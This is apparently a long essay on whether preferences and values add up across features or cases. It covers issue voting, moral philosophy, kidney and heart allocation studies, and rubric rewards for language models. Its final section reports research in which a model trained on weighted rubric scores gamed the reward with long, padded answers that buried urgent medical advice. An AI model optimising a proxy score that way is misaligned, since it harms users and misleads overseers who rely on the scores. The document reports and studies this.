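With two propositions, their model has better results under two conditions. Voters must all see the propositions as complements or all see them as substitutes, and the majority's preference on each proposition must not depend on the other. The Condorcet winner, if there is one, is then the only predictable result in a large electorate. When majority preferences form a cycle, even someone who knows exactly how common each ranking is may be unable to predict whether either proposition will pass.

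### Comparing the remedies

For ten yes/no issues, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What each voter does | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue | answers 10 questions at once | elects any Condorcet winner if all preferences are separable |
| Plurality on packages | picks 1 of 1,024 packages | the result is somebody's favorite |
| Borda count on packages | ranks 1,024 packages | never elects a Condorcet loser |
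| Short list of packages | ranks perhaps 8 packages | none that covers packages left off the list |
| Sequential voting | answers 10 questions in 10 rounds | never elects a Condorcet loser; elects any Condorcet winner if one order suits everyone and voters are sincere |
| Vote trading | answers 10 questions and bargains | avoids Condorcet losers if voters keep their promises |

For two or three related yes-or-no issues, ranking the packages is probably best, because voters have only four or eight options to rank and don't have to guess how the other issues will be decided. With more issues, it makes sense to vote in sequence and use packages only for small clusters of issues that depend on each other.

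The main drawback of voting in sequence is the number of rounds it requires. The co-owners of a building can decide at one meeting whether to install an elevator and then how much to spend on the roof, but a state can't easily hold ten elections in a row. Lacy and Niou conclude that legislatures are better suited than referendums to sequential voting and vote trading, and that referendums bring more people into a decision but lower the quality of participation.

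## Moral judgments and the limits of adding up features

Moral philosophers also try to isolate the effect of one feature, but they use a pair of imagined cases instead of a survey. They describe two acts that differ only in that feature and ask whether one is worse. If neither is, they conclude that the feature has no moral importance of its own.

### Kagan's objection to contrast cases

The most famous pair of cases comes from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith and Jones will each inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels judges the two men equally bad and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He argues that if killings are usually worse, other factors must be responsible.

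In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan objects to generalizing from this pair to every other case. Anyone who does so assumes that a factor that matters anywhere will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this rests on a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. He asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply.

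He also points out that the verdict is the opposite in other pairs. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker driving two injured people to the hospital. A boulder is rolling toward a third person, Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. Stopping to free him would take so long that both passengers would die, and it seems permissible to drive on. In the second version, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way through is to push it onto Charlie. That seems wrong, although the same people live and die in both versions.

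Rachels tested the difference between killing and letting die at one baseline, where the agent has no good reason to do either. The rescue tests it at another:

| | No good reason | Two other lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Letting someone die | wrong | permissible |
| Killing someone | wrong | wrong |

An additive score could still produce these four verdicts if an act is permissible whenever its total is at least zero. Letting someone die might score −1, killing someone −3, and saving two lives +2. But these scores make Smith's act (−3) worse than Jones's (−1), and Rachels argues that the two are equally bad.

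Warren Quinn replies to Rachels that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). He compares this to privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

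Others doubt that people can judge the bathtub pair accurately. Frances Kamm suggests that it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would bring the child back to life, but not to kill Jones, so the two cases may not be morally equal. Richard Trammell compares judging such cases to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice. If the mixtures taste the same, that doesn't show that the wines are the same.

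### Organic unities and changing reasons

The idea that values don't simply add up is older than Kagan's article. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that someone's awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, notes that arguments from contrast cases presuppose additivity, which rules out organic unities.

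For Moore, a part keeps the same value in every whole, and the extra value belongs to the combination. Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is more radical because it allows the part to count differently in different wholes. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if you learn that they stole it from a library, Dancy holds that you no longer have that reason at all.

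In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a similar puzzle about inequality. Derek Parfit imagined adding people to a population without affecting anyone who already exists. The added people have lives that are worth living but less good than everyone else's. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature but denied that it made the outcome worse. An additive view can't accept both claims, because on such a view a bad feature always lowers the total.

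The difference between Moore's picture and Dancy's is hard to detect from people's choices. Suppose borrowing the book counts 1 point in favor of returning it to the lender. Someone who thinks like Moore could keep that point after learning of the theft and add an interaction of −1. Someone who thinks like Dancy would say the borrowing now counts 0. The totals are equal, so both would return the book in the same circumstances.

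Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp, reply to Dancy that the real reason was something like "I borrowed it from its rightful owner", not simply "I borrowed it from this person". Described this way, the reason always counts in favor of returning the book, and the apparent interaction disappears.

This reply is convincing when the new description also explains other cases, as ownership does for gifts, sales and thefts. But anyone can remove an interaction by putting enough of the circumstances into the description of a feature. This is the same remedy as merging two features of a CP-net, and in the extreme case every complete outcome becomes its own feature. Redescribing features also doesn't help someone writing a questionnaire, who has to know that borrowing and theft belong together before asking about them. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) counts working out how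 factors interact as a further task, even when philosophers agree on which factors matter.

### The Moral Machine

Researchers who wanted machines to follow people's moral views began with simpler assumptions. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues summarized about 40 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, with one average effect per feature, such as being young rather than old. On average, visitors preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

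Other researchers then used the data to train models that predict how individuals and groups would judge new accidents, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*. Many of these models were linear, meaning they scored each option by a weighted sum of its features.

Both methods can hide an interaction, as averaging did for the pool and the court. If crossing against the light lowered an adult's chance of being spared but made no difference for a child, the average effect would be wrong for both groups, and a linear model with a single weight for crossing against the light would lower the child's predicted chance too.

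### How people choose between kidney patients

Much of the later research is about allocating kidneys, because more patients need one than there are kidneys available. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 and asked them to imagine serving on a hospital committee designing new allocation rules. After discussing which features of a patient should count, each person chose between two patients three times and explained their choices.

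The descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and number of past serious crimes. For each person's first comparison, a computer script took two features that the person had called relevant, set them to favor different patients, and kept the other features equal. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

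Half the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

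Keswani and colleagues argue that thresholds like these violate the additivity of linear models. The thresholds do rule out a fixed number of points per dependent, but they fit an additive utility, because a score of 0 for no dependents and 1 for one or more depends on a single feature. Two participants did describe a real interaction between features. They said that a patient's dependents matter only if the dependents are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign that the dependents are too.

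Some rules don't fit any utility function, with or without interactions. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

The rule favors A over B and B over C, because in both pairs the years are close and the winner has more dependents. But it favors C over A, because four years is too large a gap to ignore. A program that gives each patient a score can't reproduce all three choices.

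Other statements are harder to interpret. One participant gave more weight to waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were more alike in other respects. This could reflect an interaction between features, or it could reflect fixed weights, which would also make waiting time more decisive when the other differences were small. Most participants thought that assigning weights to features described their method well, though none who discussed their weights could give precise ones.

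Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgments. Several wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who fill such gaps with different assumptions at different times will give inconsistent answers. These assumptions are also unstated baselines, for features that the description leaves out.

### How often people reverse their answers

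The earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), measured how often people contradict themselves. In the larger of its two experiments, participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

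Participants departed from their own more common answer 12 to 14 percent of the time on three pairs that divided the group, and at most 1 percent of the time on three easy pairs. Only five of the 52 always gave the same answer to every repeated pair. *Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found average reversal rates of 6 to 20 percent among 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

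Reversals aren't evidence of interactions. The Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the gap between two scores, predicts them even for someone whose scores are perfectly additive. As the model predicts, Boerstler and colleagues found that people were more consistent when the scores fitted to their answers were further apart. Haste doesn't seem to cause the reversals, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

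Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate linear model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 83 percent of pairs on average. The figure was 89 percent for a simulated person who followed one rule without error, so some of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Models of two different people agreed on 78 percent, even though each was fitted to all of one person's sessions.

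These reversals limit how well any model can predict people's answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 86 percent of the time, even a perfect model of their values will predict only 86 percent of their answers. A model with interactions therefore can't outperform one without them by much.

### Rules against weights

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, compared the two kinds of model directly. Their rule-based model first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and can make the transformation depend on another feature. It then adds up the results and turns the difference between the two patients into a probability. They tested it on answers from 55 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, and on five simulated people who used rules from the interviews.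 The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, using choices it hadn't learned from:

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

For real people, the rules added almost nothing. The 4-point advantage for simulated people provides little evidence about interactions, because Cousins and colleagues didn't let any feature's transformation depend on another feature in that test. The gain came from fitting thresholds and curves, and the simulated people followed rules that the model could easily represent.

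Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well and still treat particular patients differently. According to the rule-based model, one participant cared how many years a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents. The linear model counted extra years in every patient's favor. The two models predicted 78 and 76 percent of the participant's choices, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. But they could give different answers about who should get a kidney when both patients have dependents.

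Asking more questions won't necessarily fix a model of the wrong form. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose judgments followed decision trees or depended on interactions between features, and used a program to learn linear weights from their answers. Even when the program chose the most informative questions it could, it could at best find the closest linear approximation, which still made a fairly large number of errors.

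Tests of single features can also miss differences between people and AI systems. In *Who Gets the Kidney*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 questions that people had already answered, each asking which patient to favor. Nine of the questions varied only one feature. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favored the patient with more, as most people did. But they didn't match people's choices when age and drinking habits differed too. The models in the study are now old, but a newer model could match people on the nine single-feature questions and fail to match them on the others in the same way.

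### Why simple formulas predict so well

The success of the linear model with kidney patients fits an older finding. In 1979, Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that linear formulas predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition does, even when the weights aren't optimal. Weighting every feature equally often works well.

In one of his examples, a formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) recounts the evidence from 42 couples in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. All 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they fought, so the formula was right about 40 of the 42.

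Simple linear formulas can do well even when features interact strongly. Suppose a transplant program has 0 to 10 surgeons and 0 to 10 aftercare nurses, and its benefit is the number of surgeons multiplied by the number of nurses. Surgeons are useless without nurses. Yet the best linear formula, which gives 5 points for each surgeon and 5 for each nurse and subtracts 25, explains 83 percent of the variation in benefit across the 121 possible programs. Adding staff of either kind never reduces the benefit, so a formula that rewards both is usually roughly right.

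Recent evidence also supports linear utilities in a moral setting. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating hearts. Each result listed six features, including the years of life gained per donor, the survival rate on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. Participants judged each result as a whole, whereas the official US exercises for organ allocation ask which of two attributes, such as blood type or distance, matters more if all else is equal.

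Zilberstein and colleagues' program assumed that each person's utility was linear and chose questions to narrow down the weights. It needed about 40 questions per person on average, ranging from 17 to 74. They assumed linearity partly for a practical reason. They proved that finding the best outcome for people with arbitrary utilities can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of features, even if more of each feature is never worse.

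Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The fitted weights predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent excluding those where the person had said the options were too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. Language models given these explanations, which might have revealed interactions between features, predicted at most 79 percent of this group's answers, while the linear model predicted 82 percent. With six features and people who sometimes contradict themselves, a linear model may predict about as well as any method can.

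### When a system searches for the highest score

A formula that predicts well on average can still lead to terrible choices. If the transplant program can afford ten staff, the linear formula gives 25 points to every split between surgeons and nurses. The true benefit is 25 for an even split but 0 for ten surgeons and no nurses. If a small error in the data raises the weight for surgeons from 5 to 5.1, a system looking for the highest score will hire ten surgeons and no nurses, which is one of the two worst options, even though the formula still explains about 83 percent of the variation.

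Average accuracy counts errors across all the test cases, most of which are ordinary. But a search returns one option, and options that the formula scores too highly are more likely to win, so even extremely rare mistakes can matter. Suppose ten yes/no features are each worth 1 point, except that having all ten is worse than any other outcome. A formula that adds 1 point per feature ranks 99.8 percent of pairs of outcomes correctly, but it gives the worst outcome the highest score.

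The danger therefore depends on what the system can choose from. If it picks between two ordinary kidney patients, its choice is much like those put to the people whose answers it learned from. If it picks the highest-scoring patient from thousands, or designs a whole policy, it is more likely to reach combinations of features that nobody was asked about.

Zilberstein and colleagues did go on to design a policy. They averaged the participants' weights, trained a program to allocate hearts so as to maximize the resulting score, and simulated it on US data from April to December 2019:

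| | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poorer communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
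| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The optimized policy achieved 95 percent of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy. But these percentages measure success by the fitted formula, so they can't show whether the formula left out something people care about.

This hardly matters in the comparison with the current policy. The optimized policy is better on five of the six features, and anyone who wants those improvements and can accept an extra 121 miles per heart should prefer it, however the features interact. The comparison with giving hearts to whoever would gain the most years is much less certain. Each policy is better on some features, and their scores differ by only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test questions, the fitted weights matched more than 90 percent of people's answers only when Zilberstein and colleagues allowed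 errors of up to 0.1. Asking participants which of the last two columns of the table they prefer would give better evidence than the scores.

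## Comparisons of single cases and preferences over whole policies

Participants in the heart transplant study compared the overall results of different policies. Researchers more often ask about one case at a time, such as a choice between two kidney patients, and use the answers to build a rule for every case. This method can go wrong even if the features of a case don't interact. Someone might compare any two patients by adding up points and still object to a rule that gives nearly all the kidneys to one ethnic group. For this person, the right decision in one case depends on the decisions in others, so a question about a single case also has a baseline, which is what the rule does in the other cases.

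### Rules and priorities

Flanigan and Si define a decision rule as a function $F$ that chooses one permitted output for every possible input. A person judges rules by one or more priorities. Each priority $j$ gives every rule a utility $u_j(F)$ and has a weight $\omega_j$. The weights add up to 1, and a rule's total utility is

$$U(F) = \sum_j \omega_j\,u_j(F).$$

Flanigan and Si use this total to measure how serious a mistake is, but they don't claim that people always prefer the rule with the highest total.

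Someone who prioritizes saving lives might score a rule by the share of accidents in which it spares the larger group. An egalitarian scores a rule by how much the worst-off person receives on average. Someone who prioritizes proportionality sets a target share for each group and deducts points when the rule misses a target. Someone who prioritizes equal treatment scores a rule by how often it treats matching cases alike.

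Now suppose a researcher asks whether the rule should choose $y$ or $y'$ in case $x$. Write $F_{x\to y}$ for the rule that chooses $y$ in case $x$ and otherwise does the same as $F$. According to priority $j$, the gain from choosing $y$ is

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'}).$$

A priority is perfectly separable at this question if the gain is the same number for every $F$. Saving lives is an example, because sparing five people instead of two in one accident adds the same amount whatever happens in the others. A priority is inseparable at the question if the gain is positive for some $F$ and negative for others.

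The gain may differ from baseline to baseline, but a respondent can give only one answer. Flanigan and Si assume that the respondent combines each priority's gains at all baselines into one number, such as the average or the largest, and then weighs the priorities against each other. They also assume that this number doesn't depend on which rule produced which gain.

The Bradley-Terry model and related models give each output in each case a score, $V(x,y)$. Flanigan and Si prove that these models describe exactly the people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided. If someone's answers follow such scores, a single priority with utility $\sum_x V(x, F(x))$ produces the same answers. Conversely, if every priority is perfectly separable, an analyst can calculate the scores from any baseline, because all baselines give the same gains. The two descriptions also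 give the same best rule.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to single cases therefore assumes an additive utility across cases, not just separability.

### An egalitarian whose answers cancel out

In Flanigan and Si's main example, a rule must give each of two equally valuable goods to one of two people, here called Ana and Ben. Of the four possible rules, one gives Ana both goods, one gives Ben both, and two give each person one. Under an egalitarian priority, the two rules that split the goods score 1 and the other two score 0.

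The researcher asks who should get the first good. The answer depends on who gets the second:

| Second good goes to | Utility if Ana gets the first | Utility if Ben gets the first | Gain from choosing Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | +1 |

If both baselines count alike, the reasons for choosing Ana and for choosing Ben are equally strong. The same is true when the researcher asks about the second good. The person cares a great deal about how the goods are shared, but this gives them no reason to pick one name over the other.

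Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when the gains cancel like this, with half the baselines favoring each side by the same amount. This can happen in larger examples too. With ten equally valuable goods, there are 512 ways to allocate the first nine, and giving the tenth to Ana makes the result more equal in exactly half of them and less equal in the other half.

A preference for equal treatment can also cancel out when cases are judged one at a time. If two patients are identical except for their ethnicity, and each competes in a separate case against the same third patient, someone who wants the rule to treat the two alike will accept a rule that chooses both or neither. When asked about only one case, they have no reason to choose either patient until they know the decision in the other case.

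Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is perfectly inseparable, removing it from the model and rescaling the other weights changes only how noisy the answers are. An analyst who assumes separability can therefore fit the answers perfectly without including that priority. Even if the analyst knows the priority might exist, its weight could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and no number of single-case comparisons can narrow that range.

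To see what this can cost, suppose Ana is a relative of the respondent, who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping family a weight of 0.1:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ana gets both | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each case, the equality priority cancels out and the family priority favors Ana. The analyst concludes that the respondent cares only about family and gives Ana both goods, which scores 0.10, whereas splitting them would score 0.95. The more egalitarian the respondent is, the closer this result is to the worst possible one.

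The respondent would answer less consistently than someone who cared only about family. At the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, the respondent would choose Ana about 62 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the person who cared only about family. But someone who cared only about family and answered ten times as noisily would also choose Ana 62 percent of the time, so repeating the questions can't distinguish that person from the respondent.

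### A slight preference becomes an absolute rule

Cancellation is rarely exact when cases differ. Flanigan and Si prove that an egalitarian priority is inseparable at every question in allocation problems with at least three recipients, any two of whom may compete for any good. They do not prove that the priority always cancels, so the answers may contain some evidence of it. An analyst who assumes separability will misread that evidence.

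Suppose a respondent's only priority is that Ana should get 55 percent of the goods and Ben 45 percent. With two goods, the closest a rule can come is an even split, which scores −0.005 by Flanigan and Si's formula. Giving Ana both goods scores −0.405, and giving Ben both scores −0.605.

If the other good goes to Ben, choosing Ana gains 0.6. If it goes to Ana, choosing Ana loses 0.4. When the two cases are equally likely, choosing Ana gains 0.1 on average, so the respondent leans toward Ana both times. A rule that gives Ana as much as possible fits these answers perfectly, but it leaves Ben with nothing, even though the respondent wanted Ana to have only slightly more than half.

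In other cases, no separable model fits. Inseparable priorities can produce cycles, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Flanigan and Si suggest that such mismatches may explain some of the inconsistency researchers find in people's comparisons. An analyst who sees a poor fit at least knows that something is wrong, but would see no such sign in the egalitarian example or the 55 percent example.

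### What respondents assume about the other cases

These results depend on how respondents deal with the cases they aren't asked about. The table shows what the respondent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would answer under different assumptions, and which rule the analyst would choose as a result:

| Assumption about the other good | First good | Second good | Resulting rule | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
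| Both possibilities count alike | Ana | Ana | Ana gets both | 0.10 |
| It will go to whoever gets this one | Ana | Ana | Ana gets both | 0.10 |
| Ben gets it | Ana | Ana | Ana gets both | 0.10 |
| Ana gets it | Ben | Ben | Ben gets both | 0 |
| As now, the first goes to Ana and the second to Ben | Ana | Ben | one good each | 0.95 |

If respondents assume the status quo, the equality priority does affect their answers. But the analyst may still choose a bad rule, because respondents can correct the same unfairness twice. If Ana gets everything under the status quo, each answer favors Ben, and the resulting rule is the worst of the four. As with the pool and the court, assuming the status quo leads to a best outcome only if the status quo is already one.

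The problem disappears if respondents say what they assume. "Ana if Ben gets the other good, Ben if Ana does" fully describes what the egalitarian wants, and even "it depends" would alert the analyst. In a long series of questions, respondents might also treat their earlier answers as settled, as in Lacy's model of surveys. An egalitarian would then alternate between Ana and Ben, which an analyst could easily mistake for carelessness.

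Flanigan and Si didn't test which of these assumptions people make. There is some evidence that many people make none and ignore the other cases. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine hiring for a technology company with five open roles. Some participants filled one role and others filled all five, from the same candidates. Women made up 7.4 percent of the first group's choices and 18.0 percent of the second's. The gap was smaller when people recommended authors for a real high school English course, where women made up 24.0 percent of single recommendations and 29.5 percent of recommendations made in sets of five.

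These differences shrank when Chang and colleagues drew participants' attention to diversity. If people choosing one hire had already considered every possible set of colleagues and found that the reasons balanced out, a reminder shouldn't have mattered much. It seems more likely that they hadn't thought about the rest of the group. Either way, a preference about the group has little effect on the answers an analyst gets, but neglect is easier to fix than cancellation.

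However, describing the other cases won't help everyone. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, found that people dividing payments sometimes apply fairness to one part of the payment instead of the total. People did this even when the parts were tokens worth one and two cents, which are easy to add up.

### Asking how a car should treat everyone

Research on self-driving cars allows a rough comparison of forced choices with preferences about policies. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain how the cars should be programmed. Of participants who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose women. When another group was also given the option of treating men and women equally, 97.9 percent chose it.

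Since participants were assigned to the groups at random, about 85 percent or more of people would presumably have given both answers. If saving the woman were better in each accident and the accidents didn't interact, these people should have wanted a car that always saves women. So either they cared about the policy as a whole, or they had no real preference between men and women and chose women only because they had to choose. The experiment doesn't show which. Both groups also answered questions about programming, so the experiment shows the effect of adding an option rather than of moving from single cases to policies.

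A further study asked about complete policies. In it, 89.9 percent of participants chose a car that considered only circumstances, such as how many people it would save, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend the Moral Machine's single-case method in their reply to Bigman and Gray. They point out that only Bigman and Gray's options for unequal treatment mentioned killing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in another study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

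Awad and colleagues also report data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. The slider settings clearly differed from people's choices in single accidents only for social status. Users' choices favored people of high status, but the most common slider position was equal treatment. On the age slider, most users still favored the young. This is reassuring about most features, but each slider started at the position implied by the user's earlier choices, which may have made the two methods agree more.

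### Language models compared prompt by prompt

Flanigan and Si's definitions also cover language models, with prompts as inputs and responses as outputs. Reward models assume separability across prompts, as does the theory in Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which treats each piece of preference data as one person's view on one issue. Qiu scores a model by how often its decision on an issue matches a person's preference. The score can account for how important each issue is, but not for whether someone likes a decision on one issue only in combination with a decision on another.

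Comparing single responses is harmless for many purposes. A correct answer to one prompt is better than an incorrect one whatever the model does on other prompts. But suppose someone wants a chatbot to recommend a wide range of novelists across many conversations. They can't express this preference by choosing between one response that recommends Austen and another that recommends Dickens. If Austen wins slightly more often, a model that always recommends her gets the highest score. Political balance and equal treatment of users from different groups raise the same problem.

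The theorem about perfectly inseparable priorities probably applies less often here. Prompts and responses vary so much that reasons on the two sides will rarely cancel exactly, so a priority is more likely to be misread than completely erased. Training a model on one prompt also changes its responses to similar prompts, whereas Flanigan and Si's calculation changes one case and keeps the rest fixed. An annotator who knows this might treat each choice as a precedent. As the table of assumptions shows, that doesn't help the egalitarian, because giving everything to Ana and giving everything to Ben are equally unequal. Asking annotators to choose between a set of responses from one model and a set from another would be more informative.

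### Asking for the priorities themselves

Flanigan and Si propose a method they call priority-aware learning. The learner, the program that estimates the weights, first has the person describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. It then asks about single cases and why the person chose as they did, adding any new priorities that come up. Each priority becomes a utility function over rules, so the learner can calculate how that priority should affect each answer and estimate the weights from the answers.

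With the 55 percent target, a learner given the priority wouldn't infer that Ana should get everything just because the person leans toward her in each case. But if the priority is perfectly inseparable, the method can't recover its weight from single-case answers, even when the person has described it exactly, so finding the weight requires other kinds of questions.

Turning words into a utility function is also difficult. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" specifies what a car should ignore but not what it should do. The car could choose at random, alternate between victims, or always stay on course. In their study, staying on course was the most popular of these. The choice of rule even affects separability. Staying on course is separable because the car does the same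 thing in each accident whatever happens in others, whereas alternating depends on what happened in the previous accident.

A literal translation can also produce results nobody intended. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves left or right. A rule of always staying on course treats them impartially but kills both.

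Nobody has yet tested priority-aware learning on people, and Flanigan and Si leave its formal development to future work. Their simulations tested a different improvement, letting people say they were undecided. In one setting, this reduced the total error in the estimated weights to below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions. But every simulated priority was perfectly separable, and the simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from random noise, so the results provide no evidence about preferences that depend on other cases.

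For Ana and Ben, one question about whole rules would help more than any number of questions about single goods. If the choice were between giving Ana both goods and giving each person one, the mostly egalitarian respondent would choose the split, which would show that they give family less than two-thirds of the weight. Real rules cover too many cases to list, so a researcher would have to describe them by their overall results, as in the heart transplant study.

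## Rewards built from separate criteria

Reward models score responses to each prompt separately, but they can still score each response as a whole. Training on a rubric also splits the evaluation of each response into separate criteria, so interactions between those criteria start to matter.

### From separate marks to one reward

In each round of training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a second language model, the judge, marks each one against the criteria. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The usual reward is the weighted sum of the marks, divided by the total weight:

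$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has six criteria with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
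|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests writing down each temperature | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reassures the parent | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.52** | **0.70** |

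The long answer gets the higher reward even though it omits the most important advice. Raising the essential criterion's weight above 2.3, the combined weight of the others, would make any answer that meets it score higher than any answer that doesn't. But a model that often fails the essential criterion could still increase its reward by meeting the easy ones.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. They trained a small model with each method on medical and science questions, and the overall mark gave the best results. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the model trained on overall marks scored up to 31 percent higher than one trained with a judge that had no criteria. This comparison shows the benefit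 of giving the judge criteria, but it doesn't measure the harm of adding up separate marks.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured that harm directly. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts and scored the model's answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

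Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. A language model rather than clinicians scored the answers, but two judges from different companies also compared them without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66 percent of the time, and the other 94 percent.

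An experiment with edited answers suggests this happened because easy additions raised the reward far more than getting the main decision right. The researchers altered the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice subtracted only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did.

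The next step was to change one part of the training at a time:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
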